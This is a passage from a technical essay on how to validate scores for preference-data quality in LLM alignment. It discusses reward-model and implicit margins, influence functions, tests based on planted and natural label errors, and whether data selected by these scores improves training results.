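They are not fully independent, however. FsfairX was trained on several preference datasets, including Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback itself, and TuluDPO also contains UltraFeedback pairs. This overlap could inflate agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-4's labels are right on 80% of pairs. A second judge that is also right on 80%, and whose errors are independent of GPT-4's, will agree with GPT-4 on 68%. If that judge instead copies GPT-4's label on a random half of the pairs, agreement rises to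 84%, although the judge is no more accurate than before.

Human choices are a less direct comparison. As the first section described, a reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings matched people's choices on about 67% of the pairs in two other datasets, a little below the 70 to 80% that Djuhera and colleagues found. The prompts differ and people disagree with one another, both of which could contribute to the gap. A reward model may also predict another model's preferences more accurately than a person's.

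Djuhera and colleagues call the remaining 20 to 30% of pairs misaligned, and describe the pairs on which FsfairX agrees with the label as correctly preferred. These terms treat the reward model as the standard for judging the labels. That choice needs justification, as in Cronbach and Meehl's example of the psychiatrist. Earlier experiments found that FsfairX's scores match human judgments well, which is a reason to take its disagreements with the labels seriously, but not to treat each one as an error in the data.

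Many of the disagreements may concern pairs with no right answer. UltraFeedback sometimes gives both responses the same score, and Djuhera and colleagues note that choosing between them is then arbitrary. No judge can be expected to agree with arbitrary labels more than half the time. If a fifth of the pairs in a dataset were ties of this kind and a reward model agreed with 80% of the other labels, overall agreement would be 74%, which is within the observed range.

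The HelpSteer labels have a different problem. People rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues made pairs by comparing the average ratings. Verbosity then counts for as much as correctness, so the response labelled as chosen may just be the longer one. When FsfairX scores the other response higher, the individual ratings may still be accurate and the averaging may be at fault. Djuhera and colleagues call their use of mean scores simplistic. Most HelpSteer margins were also close to zero, which suggests that the responses in a pair were often about equally good.

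To check that the results didn't depend on one reward model, Djuhera and colleagues rescored TuluDPO and ORPO with a Skywork model. The two sets of margins had similar distributions, although Skywork gave more large margins in both directions. Similar distributions can't establish convergent validity, which requires the scores to agree pair by pair. For example, randomly shuffling the FsfairX margins among the pairs would leave their distribution unchanged but reduce their correlation with the original margins to about zero.

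### A second opinion from GPT-4

Huang and colleagues checked individual pairs to defend their choice of alignment potential (M_AP) over M₊, the version that keeps the margins' signs. They took the top 10% of pairs by each score, sampled 1,000 for annotation, and asked GPT-4 which response was better. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels notably more often on the pairs M_AP selected. They found the same difference in datasets of Gemma and Llama responses.

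The result fits the paper's argument that M₊ favors pairs that the reward model has mislabelled, like the question about Zulu soldiers. If GPT-4 tends to agree with the language model in these cases, the language model's probabilities contain some information that the reward model's scores lack.

But the two groups of pairs probably also differ in their explicit margins. An M₊ of 7 can come from an explicit margin of 2 and an implicit margin of −5, whereas an M_AP of 7 requires an explicit margin of at least 7. If the pairs selected by M_AP have larger explicit margins on average, GPT-4 may agree with their labels for that reason alone. Comparing pairs with equal explicit margins would show whether the implicit margin adds anything. The check also has no random sample or group selected by explicit margin alone, so it shows that M_AP's pairs have fewer disputed labels than M₊'s, but not that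 they have fewer than the rest of the dataset.

GPT-4 is also not a fully independent check. Reward models, including FsfairX, are often trained on its ratings, and it may share preferences with the language models whose probabilities enter both scores. For example, if GPT-4 rates one-word answers low, as SimPO's formula may do, it will agree with the language model on many pairs for a reason unrelated to which answer is right. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 can make mistakes, and claim only that agreement with it makes errors less likely. This is reasonable if the two judges' mistakes are at least partly independent. Pairs with verifiable answers, such as arithmetic problems, would offer a test that doesn't depend on any model's preferences.

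### Length, style and the quality of prompts

To establish a score's discriminant validity, researchers also have to show that it doesn't merely track some simpler property of the text. The evidence on this is patchy. The most direct evidence about response length comes from Gao and colleagues, who report that their method of keeping pairs with low validation loss tends to favor longer responses. They attribute this to a possible bias in the data. If the models used length as a shortcut, the loss would measure both how typical a pair's lengths are and how hard its content is to learn.

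Subject matter is another possible confound. Gao and colleagues note that their difficult pairs are often mathematical. Mathematics may well be hard for a model with 7 billion parameters, so some of this pattern is to be expected from a valid measure of difficulty. But mathematical pairs also differ from others in format and vocabulary, and a model that saw few of them in training will have high losses on them whatever their difficulty. Comparing losses within each subject would remove this confound.

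Some evidence suggests that explicit margins do not mainly reflect style. In the code dataset, Djuhera and colleagues noticed pairs in which both programs did the same thing and the chosen one just had extra comments. FsfairX gave these pairs small margins, whereas a reward model that responded mainly to the appearance of a careful answer should have given larger ones.

The evidence on prompts is less reassuring. Djuhera and colleagues had a language model rate the quality of every prompt, meaning its clarity and structure, from very poor to excellent, and its difficulty from very easy to very hard. In most datasets, FsfairX gave higher rewards to the chosen responses when the prompts were of higher quality. They conclude that poorly written instructions may lead to poorer alignment.

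A clear question makes a good answer easier to write, which could explain this result. But rewards also rose with the difficulty of the prompt, and harder questions should, if anything, produce worse answers. Perhaps hard prompts draw longer and more technical responses, which the reward model scores higher. Or the score may depend partly on the prompt itself, since a reward model takes the prompt and response together as input, and the Bradley-Terry loss never penalizes it for adding the same bonus to every response to a well-written prompt.

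Such a bonus would make the reward of a single response a poor measure of its quality, but it would leave the margin unchanged. Djuhera and colleagues found that the rewards of rejected responses also rose with prompt quality, so some of the effect should cancel out in the margin. However, they state in an appendix that prompt quality correlates strongly with reward margins, although their plots show its relationship with rewards. Developers who keep pairs whose chosen response has a high reward will select partly by prompt, which may not happen if they keep pairs with large margins instead.

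### Flipping the hardest labels

Gao and colleagues tested whether high-loss pairs are simply mislabelled. They sorted a carefully cleaned dataset of about 7,000 pairs from low loss to high and trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on it in that order. The model improved at first, then got worse as it reached the high-loss pairs. When they repeated the training with the labels of the last 40% reversed, the model still got worse, although reversing the labels should have prevented this if most of them had been wrong.

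They also tested two other explanations for the decline. A sudden change in the kind of pair might have made the model forget what it had learned, so they mixed randomly chosen pairs into every batch. They also tried higher and lower learning rates. Neither change prevented the decline. They conclude that difficult pairs are not necessarily errors, but exceed what the model can learn.

The flip is good evidence that mislabelling is not the main cause, at least in this dataset. It is much weaker evidence of how many labels are wrong, because reversing a whole group of labels corrects the wrong ones and corrupts the right ones. Suppose that 30% of the hardest 2,800 labels are wrong. Reversing all of them fixes 840 and spoils 1,960, so the share of wrong labels rises from 30% to 70%. If right and wrong labels have equal and opposite effects on training, the reversal helps only when more than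 half of the labels are wrong. A failed flip is therefore compatible with any error rate from zero to about half.

The errors might also be concentrated at the hardest end of the ranking. For example, 70% of the labels might be wrong among the hardest 5% of pairs, and 20% among the next 35%. Reversing the labels of the hardest 5% would then help, but reversing the full 40% would do harm, because only about 26% of those labels are wrong. Repeating the experiment with 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the labels reversed would show whether the errors are concentrated in this way. Near-ties would give a different pattern, because a label that carries almost no information has little effect whether or not it is reversed.

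The dataset also matters. Gao and colleagues ran the flip on their cleaner dataset, but difficult pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which they connect with earlier reports that UltraFeedback contains mislabelled pairs. Their explanation suggests that wrong labels probably contribute to high losses in UltraFeedback, the dataset that most researchers use.

For UltraFeedback, they made a more selective correction, reversing only the labels that ArmoRM disputed. This raised the length-adjusted win rate on a standard test from 15.1% to 15.4% for a Mistral model and from 18.2% to 19.1% for a Llama model. They read these small gains as further evidence that labelling errors are not the main problem. But a reward model that is wrong about many of the labels it disputes would also produce small gains, because its good and bad corrections would largely cancel out. The experiment therefore can't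 separate the amount of mislabelling from ArmoRM's accuracy in detecting it.

Results from Deng and colleagues complicate the meaning of "difficult". They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on small subsets of three datasets and tracked how fast the training loss fell. It fell quickly for the pairs with the most positive margins, as expected, but just as quickly for the pairs with the most negative margins, which have the highest losses. Only the pairs with margins near zero were slow to learn.

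This appears to contradict the finding by Gao and colleagues that models learn high-loss pairs last, but the two groups measured different things. Gao and colleagues trained models on a mixture of pairs and tested them on pairs they had not seen. In a mixture, a model learns pairs that go against the majority late or never, because the rest of the data trains it toward the opposite preference. Deng and colleagues trained on the negative pairs alone, and a model can easily learn to prefer worse answers if all its examples favor them. On this reading, a very high loss often means that a pair conflicts with the other pairs, and the pairs that are hard to learn in the ordinary sense are the near-ties.

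The two experiments also looked at different parts of the ranking. The subsets used by Deng and colleagues contained 2,000 pairs, or 2 to 3% of each dataset, and Gao and colleagues reversed 40%. Both results would fit a ranking with a small group of consistently reversed labels at the extreme, followed by a much larger group of near-ties and genuinely difficult pairs. No one has confirmed this by having people check the labels at each level of loss.

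### What a factor model would add

Reading a matrix by eye becomes hard when the pattern is less clear than in the two examples above. A latent factor model turns Campbell and Fiske's rules into equations. It adds an influence from the method to the earlier equations for a reflective construct:

score = a · construct + m · method + error

Suppose that every score, construct and method influence has a variance of 1, and that the method influences are unrelated to the constructs and to one another. Two methods of measuring one construct then correlate at a₁ × a₂. Three methods give three such correlations, which are enough to solve for the three weights. For the explicit margin in the first matrix,

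a² = (0.56 × 0.64) / 0.56 = 0.64

so label correctness accounts for 64% of the variance in the explicit margin. The same calculation on the second matrix gives 0.15 × 0.25 / 0.15, or only 25%. The two constructs correlate at about 0.3 in both examples, so in the second matrix the constructs alone would make the reward model's scores for correctness and ease correlate at about 0.05. They actually correlate at 0.60. The other 0.55 comes from the method, and if the method affects both scores equally, it accounts for 55% of the variance in the explicit margin, more than twice as much as correctness does.

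With only two methods, this model is not identified, meaning that the data allow more than one solution. A correlation of 0.56 between an explicit and an implicit margin could mean weights of 0.8 and 0.7, 0.6 and 0.93, or many other combinations. Exact coefficients from Deng and colleagues would therefore not have settled how well either margin measures the construct. A third method of measuring it is necessary.

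The methods must also be separate, or the researcher must have enough correlations to estimate how they are related. The example with two constructs and three methods has 15 correlations. If the method influences may correlate with one another, the model has 16 unknowns: six weights for the constructs, six for the methods, one correlation between the constructs and three among the methods. Fifteen correlations cannot determine 16 unknowns, however large the sample. Three constructs and three methods give 36 correlations for 24 unknowns, so researchers usually want at least three of each. Preference strength would be a natural third construct.

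A factor model that assumes its methods are unrelated gives misleading results when they are related. A reward model trained on people's choices will share some of their biases, such as a preference for long answers. The two will agree partly because of these biases, and the factor model will count the biases as part of the construct. Validation loss and implicit margin from the same model cause a worse version of this problem, because they would look like two methods in near-perfect agreement and would outweigh all the other measures. M_AP should be left out of the factor model for a similar reason.

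Even when a factor model is identified, researchers still have to work out what its factors represent. A factor shared by several preference scores could be response length, much as the "capability" factor in Kearns's analysis appeared to be a proxy for model size. Researchers can test for this by adding length to the factor model as a separate variable and checking how much of the factor remains.

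Preference datasets have more than enough pairs for this kind of analysis. With 60,000 pairs, the standard error of a weak correlation is about 0.004. Human measurements are scarcer, but a sample of 1,000 pairs would bring the standard error for those correlations to about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish the first matrix from the second. If five people answered two questions about each pair in that sample, the human part of the matrix would cost about $6,700, at the estimate of $0.67 per annotation that Lee and colleagues cite.

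## Whether scores separate pairs known to be good from pairs known to be bad

A known-groups test can show which of two disagreeing scores is wrong about a pair, which a correlation between them cannot. Researchers start with pairs whose labels they know to be right or wrong from a source unrelated to the score under test, then check whether the wrongly labeled pairs score worse.

Researchers usually summarize the result with the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. To draw the curve, they choose a cutoff, flag every pair that scores worse, and record the share of wrong labels flagged (sensitivity) and the share of right labels not flagged (specificity). Moving the cutoff raises one rate and lowers the other, and the curve shows all the combinations. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly drawn pair with a wrong label scores worse than a randomly drawn pair with a right one.

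Suppose two wrongly labelled pairs have signed margins of −1 and 0.5, and three correctly labelled pairs have margins of 0, 1 and 2. The wrongly labelled pair has the lower margin in five of the six comparisons between the groups, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A score unrelated to the groups has an AUC of about 0.5. An AUC far below 0.5 means the score separates the groups in the wrong direction.

When the good pairs have correct labels and the bad pairs have incorrect ones, a high AUC is evidence that the score measures label correctness. A good measure of difficulty could have a low AUC on the same test, since many difficult pairs have correct labels.

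### What a flag is worth

A fairly accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the pairs it flags. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a dataset are wrong and that a detector has 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Among 1,000 pairs, it flags 80 of the 100 wrong labels and 180 of the 900 right ones. Only 80 of the 260 flagged pairs, or about 31%, are mislabeled.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the developer does next. Deleting the 260 pairs leaves 740, of which 20 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 10% to 2.7%. Reversing their labels corrects 80 but makes 180 others wrong, which doubles the error rate to 20%. The AUC is the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common errors are.

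The share of flagged pairs is also a poor estimate of the share of wrong labels. In this example, the detector flags 26% of the pairs, but only 10% of the labels are wrong.

### Five sources of known groups

The table lists five ways to obtain such groups, starting with the one that depends least on anyone's judgment of the responses.

| Source | What decides which pairs are bad | Main weakness |
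|---|---|---|
| Random flips | A random number generator | People don't make mistakes at random |
| Deliberately biased labels | A rule, such as always choosing the longer response | A detector built around the same rule has an unfair advantage |
| Checkable answers | A calculation, or whether a program works | Many prompts have no checkable answer |
| Expert re-annotation | Careful readers | Experts also make mistakes and have tastes |
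| Unanimous and split votes | Other judges | Judges can share a bias, and a split vote doesn't make a label wrong |

Errors that are easier to be sure of tend to be less realistic. Randomly flipped labels are the easiest to be sure of and the least like the errors annotators make. Even so, some flipped labels are correct, because flipping a label that was already wrong corrects it.

### Planted length and sycophancy bias

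In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) planted two kinds of bias in Anthropic's helpfulness data and compared several ways of finding it. They wanted a tool for cleaning datasets, but the comparison also works as a known-groups test of the scores.

To introduce length bias, the researchers picked a fifth of 15,000 pairs at random and labelled the longer response in each as chosen. This changed 6.56% of the 15,000 labels, because the longer response had often been chosen already. The other bias was sycophancy, a preference for responses that flatter or agree with the user. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rated each response's sycophancy from 1 to 5. The researchers swapped a pair's labels if the chosen response was less sycophantic than the rejected one by less than 1.5 points, which changed 4.17% of the labels. The models' ratings correlated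 0.56 with those of two researchers, whose ratings correlated 0.62 with each other.

They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each biased dataset and used it to score the same pairs. One score, confidence, is the probability that the reward model gives to the labelled preference. It equals σ of the signed explicit margin, so confidence, margin and loss all rank the pairs identically. Another, entropy, depends only on the absolute margin and is highest when that probability is near 50%. Two more measure how far the reward model's internal representation of a pair is from those of a set of validation pairs.

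The method that Min and colleagues favor is an influence function. It estimates how the loss on the validation pairs would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

influence = −g_val · H⁻¹ · g_pair

Here g_pair is the gradient of the loss on the training pair, which is the direction in parameter space in which that loss rises fastest, and g_val is the gradient of the loss on the validation pairs. The matrix H corrects for how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. A positive influence means that training on the pair raises the validation loss. The validation set for length bias was 2,629 pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, and the set for sycophancy was 171 pairs in which the chosen response was less sycophantic.

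The table gives each AUC and the share of flagged pairs that were planted when the cutoff is set to catch 80% of the planted pairs. The shares are calculated from the reported specificities and the numbers of planted labels.

| Score | Length: AUC | Length: flags that are right | Sycophancy: AUC | Sycophancy: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.800 | 14.3% | 0.711 | 6.4% |
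| Confidence | 0.616 | 8.1% | 0.585 | 4.7% |
| Entropy | 0.589 | 7.8% | 0.533 | 4.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.576 | 7.2% | 0.560 | 4.4% |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.582 | 7.5% | 0.533 | 4.3% |

Flagging pairs at random would be right 6.6% of the time for length and 4.2% for sycophancy. Confidence, and therefore the signed explicit margin, is barely better. This counts against using the margin as a sign of label correctness, but the test was hard because the reward model had trained on the biased labels for four epochs (complete passes through the data). That gave it time to learn some of them, and learning a wrong label raises its margin. A validation loss like the one Gao and colleagues use avoids this problem because it comes from a model that has not seen the pair. The experiment included neither such a loss nor an implicit margin.

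Swapping a label doesn't change the absolute margin from a fixed reward model, so the small separation found for entropy must come from the training on swapped labels or from the kind of pair that the rule selected.

Of these scores, only influence detects length bias better than the crude rule of flagging every pair whose chosen response is longer. That rule would give an AUC of about 0.64, because the planting changed about a third of the labels in the selected fifth, which implies that the chosen response was shorter in roughly a third of the original pairs.

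Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro which response in each pair was more helpful, and flagged pairs where the model disagreed with the label. At the same false alarm rate, influence detected more of the planted labels than either model. It beat GPT-4o by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for sycophancy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro by 25.6% for length and 11.9% for sycophancy.

Influence had an advantage, however, because the researchers picked its validation pairs by length or sycophancy rating, the same properties they had used to plant the errors. When they replaced the validation set for length with pairs in which the chosen response was longer, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202. The score still separated the groups about as well as before, but it now ranked the planted errors among the most helpful pairs. When they used 145 HelpSteer2 pairs in which the chosen response was shorter,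 the AUC was 0.620, no better than the crude length rule.

An influence score therefore measures a pair's training value for one validation set. It finds wrong labels to the extent that the validation set accurately reflects what makes a response good. The set can be small, because the AUC stopped improving at about 50 pairs for length and 100 for sycophancy.

### Mistakes that were already in the data

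Min and colleagues next computed influence on Anthropic's original labels, without planting any errors. Four annotators, two of whom were authors of the paper, judged the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence and 100 random ones without seeing the labels.

| Pairs | Label wrong | Label right | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful, length validation set | 47 | 38 | 15 |
| Random, length experiment | 13 | 69 | 18 |
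| Most harmful, sycophancy validation set | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Random, sycophancy experiment | 33 | 59 | 8 |

In one of the mislabelled pairs, the user asks how long it takes to become a US citizen. The chosen response is several paragraphs of rambling guesswork about immigration procedures, while the rejected one mentions the five-year residence requirement.

The score finds natural errors as well as planted ones. Still, 38 of the 100 most suspicious labels in the length experiment were right, so reversing all 100 would correct 47 labels and make 38 wrong. For sycophancy, the flagged pairs had less than twice as many errors as the random pairs, because errors were already so common in that part of the dataset.

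Using random samples as the "good" group can also lower the measured AUCs. If 13% of the labels were wrong before any errors were planted, the "good" group contained about twice as many natural errors as there were planted ones. For a detector that caught both kinds equally well, the natural errors it caught would count as false positives, and a measured AUC of 0.80 would correspond to a true one of about 0.85.

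But the 13% is uncertain, because the new annotators make mistakes too. Suppose that 5% of the original labels were wrong and that the new annotators erred on 10% of pairs, independently. They would dispute 14% of the labels, and about two-thirds of the disputes would be their own mistakes. If several experts judged each pair, and a label counted as wrong only when nearly all of them rejected it, the group of labels counted as wrong would be smaller but would contain proportionally fewer correct labels.

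In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) also deleted harmful pairs without checking whether their labels were wrong. They used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from TL;DR and a reward model with 1 billion parameters. Deleting the 10% of pairs with the worst influence on 100 validation pairs raised accuracy by at most 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. With 1,000 test pairs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the test could not have detected a gain of this size.

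The experiment provides even less evidence about label correctness. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the original posts to save computation and kept only the summaries. If an annotator rejected a fluent summary because it misstated the post, the label was right, but the reward model lacked the post needed to detect the error. Such a pair could look harmful for that reason alone.

They also tried gradient similarity, a simpler score that leaves out H. It agreed strongly with influence about which pairs were worst, yet deleting its worst pairs worked no better than deleting random ones. If the two lists are so similar, the difference between their deletion results is probably noise. The two scores agreed about which pairs were best little more than chance would predict.

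### Code and other checkable answers

Some pairs can be labeled without an annotator. If the prompt asks for 17 × 24, a response that gives 408 is right and one that gives 418 is wrong, whatever their style. However, a response can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a score that works on arithmetic may not work on career advice.

Code with deliberately inserted bugs offers a similar check. As the previous section described, the reward model FsfairX agreed with 70 to 80% of the labels in four general datasets and with a larger share in a dataset of code pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that people and reward models can tell code responses apart more easily because faults such as syntax errors and missing features stand out more than the faults in ordinary answers.

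The gap could also come from label errors. Suppose FsfairX picks the better response 85% of the time on every kind of pair. If all the code labels are right, its choices will match 85% of them. If 15% of the labels in a general dataset are wrong, and these errors are independent of FsfairX's, its choices will match only about 75% of the labels, even though it is just as accurate. Inserting similar errors into general answers, such as a wrong date in a biography, would help separate the two explanations.

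The code dataset isn't a perfect known group either, since it includes the pairs that differ only in their comments. Researchers would have to run the programs and leave out pairs in which both work. Inserted bugs may also be easier to notice than the ones programmers make by accident.

### Unanimous and split votes

When answers can't be checked, researchers sometimes treat agreement among judges as a sign that a label is right. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (Ryu, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Three language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3) each picked the better of two corrections. Four people then judged 50 pairs on which the models had all agreed and 50 on which they had split two to one.

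At least three of the four people agreed on a winner for 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split ones. Their choice matched the models' majority in 24 of the 31 unanimous pairs (77.4%) and 11 of the 19 split pairs (57.9%). With so few pairs, the gap could easily be due to chance.

People contradicted the models on nearly the same number of unanimous pairs (7) and split pairs (8). However, they had no clear favorite on 31 split pairs, compared with 19 of the 50 unanimous ones. Split votes therefore seem to mark near-ties and matters of taste more than wrong labels, and a metric that separates unanimous pairs from split ones is more likely to measure preference strength than label correctness.

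Unanimity also improves accuracy only modestly. On a separate set of pairs with human judgments, the three models were right 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of the time, and their unanimous choices were right 83.1%. If their mistakes had been independent, unanimous choices would have been right about 97% of the time, so the models must share many of their errors. When Ryu and colleagues asked which correction stayed closer to the original meaning, even the unanimous answers matched people's only 56.1% of the time.

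### Why planted errors are easier to find

Random flips fall on clear pairs and near-ties alike. Natural errors probably gather on pairs that are hard to judge, a pattern called instance-dependent noise because the chance of an error depends on the pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe it as a process with two steps. An annotator prefers the response labelled chosen with probability p, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Something else, such as a distraction, then reverses the recorded label with probability ε, which varies from pair to pair. The probability of the recorded label is

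(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

The same formula shows why flips on clear pairs are easier to detect. Suppose ε is 0.2, and annotators prefer response A to response B 90% of the time in a clear pair and 55% of the time in a near-tie. If the recorded label favors B in both pairs, the chance that it was flipped is 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%, for the clear pair, but only 0.11 / 0.47, or 23%, for the near-tie. Even a detector with the exact probabilities could hardly distinguish a flipped near-tie from an unflipped one.

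Xu and colleagues estimate ε from the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the model, and their implicit rewards. They tested this by planting flips in UltraFeedback, and the estimates clearly separated the flipped pairs from the rest. But they had first excluded every pair whose two scores differed by 0.5 or less, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. This removed many of the near-ties on which natural errors are likely to occur.

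The researchers also planted the label errors in a way that suited the method. They used a formula based on the same kinds of features as the detector's to give each pair a flip probability, then reversed every label whose probability was above 0.8. The detector was given only the length features, which made its task harder, but there was still a fixed rule to learn. Its features are averages and absolute differences, so they stay the same when the label is swapped. On natural data, its estimate could therefore show which pairs are prone to error, but not which labels are wrong.

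It is also uncertain how common natural errors are. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five datasets. Cleanlab is a program that flags labels to which a trained classifier gives a low probability. The last column of the table shows results for the detector from the start of this section, with 80% sensitivity and specificity, assuming that Cleanlab's estimates are correct.

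| Dataset | Labels flagged by Cleanlab | Share of the other detector's flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 1.44% | 6% |
| HelpSteer | 3.58% | 13% |
| UltraFeedback | 6.09% | 21% |
| HH-RLHF | 38.97% | 72% |
| SHP | 47.77% | 79% |

The same detector would be nearly useless for correcting labels in one dataset and quite good in another. But the share of labels flagged is not the share that are wrong. Min and colleagues' annotators disputed 13% and 33% of labels in two random samples of HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, both below the 39% that Cleanlab flagged for HH-RLHF.

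Part of the difference may arise because Pan and colleagues model single responses rather than pairs. A mediocre response can be the better one in one pair and the worse one in another, so a classifier given only that response will get many such labels "wrong". If it could only guess, it would contradict about half of them, which is close to the figure for SHP.

Low estimates of label error can also mislead. Cleanlab flags about 6% of UltraFeedback's labels, whereas scores from the reward model FsfairX contradict 20 to 30% of the preferences in a pairwise version of the dataset. Pan and colleagues take the 6% as evidence that the original labels are clean enough to use as ground truth in their tests. However, their main experiments use text representations from FsfairX, which was trained on UltraFeedback. If the Cleanlab estimate also used these representations, it may have missed some wrong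 labels because FsfairX had already learned them.

A bias that most annotators share is even harder to find this way. Pan and colleagues propose leaving out labels that conflict with those of similar texts, but they acknowledge that this may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. If annotators nearly always prefer the longer answer, a label for the longer answer will match the labels of similar texts, and the rare label for a shorter, more accurate answer will look like the mistake. Margins and losses from a model trained on those labels have the same problem.

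UltraFeedback would be a good source of natural errors because so many experiments on these metrics use it. Some of its mistakes are easy to confirm, such as the label on the question about Zulu soldiers, which comes from a version that a reward model had relabelled. If 13% of labels were wrong, as in one of the random samples from HH-RLHF, experts would have to read about 770 random pairs to find 100 errors. Reading only the pairs where FsfairX's scores contradict the label would be faster, but it would mostly find errors that a reward model can detect, and a test on those errors would favor the explicit margin.

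## Whether scores predict the results of training

Researchers who propose a metric usually test it by training models and seldom check its flags by hand. They rank a dataset by the score, then train one copy of a model on the best-scoring pairs and another on an equal number of random pairs. If the first copy does better on a benchmark, the score has predicted training value, at least for that model, dataset, number of pairs and judge.

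The result is evidence about the subset as a whole, and less so about single pairs. Suppose the 2,000 highest-scoring pairs all train a model to decline requests for medical diagnoses. Each might be worth training on alone, but after the first few hundred the rest add little. A random subset that covers more topics could produce better results, even if most of its pairs are worth less individually. A score can therefore rank single pairs well even when training on the highest-scoring subset works no better than training on a random one.

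Many of these experiments use AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. The trained model answers each instruction, and a GPT-4 model compares the answer with one that GPT-4 wrote earlier. A length-controlled version of the win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. At a win rate of 18%, the standard error from using only 805 instructions is about 1.4 points, so two models can differ by three or four points by chance. This margin is somewhat smaller in practice because both models answer the same instructions, but it doesn't include random variation between training runs.

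### Scattered and concentrated label errors

A training experiment is a poor test of label correctness. When Shen and colleagues swapped 30% of labels at random, reward models kept about 79 to 95% of their best accuracy, and a little algebra explains why the loss was not larger. If annotators prefer response A to B with probability p, the chance that a label favors A after the swaps is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

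This is above 0.5 whenever p is, so the best-fitting reward model still ranks A above B, but with a smaller margin. The smaller margin doesn't affect accuracy, which depends only on the ranking.

Label noise makes the ranking harder to learn. With 30% of labels wrong, the preference is only 0.4 times as strong in the data, so estimating a near-tie as well as with clean labels takes about six times as many pairs (1/0.4²). With 10% wrong, the factor is 0.8, and 1,000 pairs are about as informative as 640 clean ones. A perfect detector would delete the 100 wrong pairs and leave 900 clean ones, which is like having 40% more data. If the dataset is already large, that may not change a benchmark score noticeably, so a metric could find every wrong label and still show almost no benefit in training.

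Errors that are all in the same direction are different. Deng and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the 3-billion-parameter models they had trained on subsets of 2,000 pairs. The table gives the win rates in percent.

| Pairs used for training | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
| Explicit margin: most positive | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| Explicit margin: near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
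| Explicit margin: most negative | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Implicit margin: most positive | 30.75 | 92.25 | 89.81 |
| Implicit margin: near zero | 43.00 | 81.25 | 77.14 |
| Implicit margin: most negative | 19.75 | 32.00 | 37.02 |
| Both margins combined | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Whole dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

On UltraFeedback, training on pairs with very negative explicit margins cut the win rate from 83% to 26%. Random swaps leave a majority of correct labels to learn from, but a subset of consistently reversed preferences teaches the model to prefer worse answers.

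### Two margins, three datasets

Which margin selects better training pairs differs between the first two datasets. Compared with training on random pairs, training on pairs with the largest explicit margins scored almost 20 points higher on TL;DR but 2 points lower on HH-RLHF. Training on pairs with the largest implicit margins scored almost 16 points lower than random on TL;DR but 8 points higher on HH-RLHF. Deng and colleagues used 400 test prompts for each dataset, which gives a standard error of about 2.6 points for the difference on HH-RLHF. The explicit margin's small deficit there is best treated as a tie, but the other three differences are too large to attribute to the choice of prompts.

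They attribute the explicit margin's result on HH-RLHF to the reward model, which was judging kinds of behavior it had not learned about. They don't explain the implicit margin's failure on TL;DR, but the bottom row of the table suggests a reason. Training on all of TL;DR gave a win rate of 36.75%, worse than training on 2,000 random pairs, so the dataset seems to teach something undesirable by GPT-4's standard. The implicit margin came from a model trained on a sample of the same dataset, and is largest for pairs that fit what that model learned. Selecting by it would concentrate whatever the dataset teaches, good or bad. On HH-RLHF, where training on everything worked well, training on the pairs with the largest implicit margins worked equally well. If this explanation is right, the implicit margin measures how typical a pair is of its dataset.

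The result for the combined score is harder to explain. On TL;DR, the model trained on pairs selected with the combined score won 83.25% of comparisons, 17 points more than with the explicit margin alone, even though using the implicit margin alone made results worse. The implicit margin may have removed pairs that the reward model had misjudged. Whatever the reason, a score that fails the usual test can still be useful when combined with another.

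The bottom row also shows that 2,000 random pairs beat the full dataset on TL;DR and UltraFeedback. The comparison group therefore matters when papers report, as they often do, that a small selected subset beat the full dataset.

In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of the data, to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models. They compared selection by explicit margin, which comes from a reward model, with selection by implicit margin, which comes from a language model. The better filter depended on how the data had been labelled. On the original UltraFeedback, selecting pairs with large implicit margins gave length-controlled win rates of 19.3% and 29.7% for the two models, compared with 16.6% and 26.3% for large explicit margins. On a version in which a reward model called PairRM had picked the best and worst of five new responses, large explicit margins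 gave 21.1% and 35.1%, compared with 18.9% and 33.7% for large implicit margins. The original labels contain more mistakes and ties, and the implicit margin may be better at identifying the ones that don't fit because it comes from a model trained on those same labels.

### Why small margins also win

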